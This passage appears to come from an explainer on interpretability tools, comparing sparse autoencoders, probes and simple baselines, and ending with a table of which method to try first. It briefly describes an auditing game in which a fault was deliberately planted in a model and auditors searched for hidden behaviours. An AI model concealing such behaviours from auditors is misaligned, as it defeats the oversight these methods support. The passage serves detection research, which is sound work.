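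Similarly, in an auditing game that Marks worked on, SAE techniques first looked like the best way to find a fault planted in a model, but searching the training data by meaning also proved effective. Natural language autoencoders helped most when the auditors had no access to the training data. Extraction may therefore be most useful without that access, which outside auditors often lack. Shone and Dunlap's neuron-by-neuron method for comparing two versions of a model helped an auditor find hidden behaviours without any dictionary, so a crosscoder trained for such comparisons should at least outperform it.

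Marks thinks discovery accounts for only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability, and that a larger part comes from cases where the problem is known but nobody can collect data that isolates it. The biography classifier that confused gender with profession was such a case, because there was no data to train a probe for gender alone, but a person could still judge which latents to remove. Even in this case, the simple baseline of deleting gendered words from the biographies worked well. Marks accepts that this makes the result less impressive but maintains that the approach could still matter for properties that no list of words can capture.

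### Which method to try first

A prompt is the first thing to try for changing a model's behaviour, and a steering method should outperform it without causing more side effects. The table covers detection and discovery. A lack of labelled examples is less of an obstacle than it used to be, since AxBench's machine-written examples cost less than a cent per concept.

| Situation | Try first | Baseline it must beat |
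|---|---|---|
| Known property, with labels | Logistic regression or a difference of means on the activations | A classifier that counts words, and a language model asked to judge the text |
| Known property, without labels | A probe trained on examples that a language model writes. If no examples can isolate the property, SAE latents chosen by reading their labels | A language model asked to judge the text or, for removing a property, deleting the words that reveal it |
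| Unknown property | SAE latents that differ most between two sets of text, or natural language autoencoder descriptions when auditing a model without its training data | Searching and reading the data, k-means clusters, and the text that most excites an ordinary probe |
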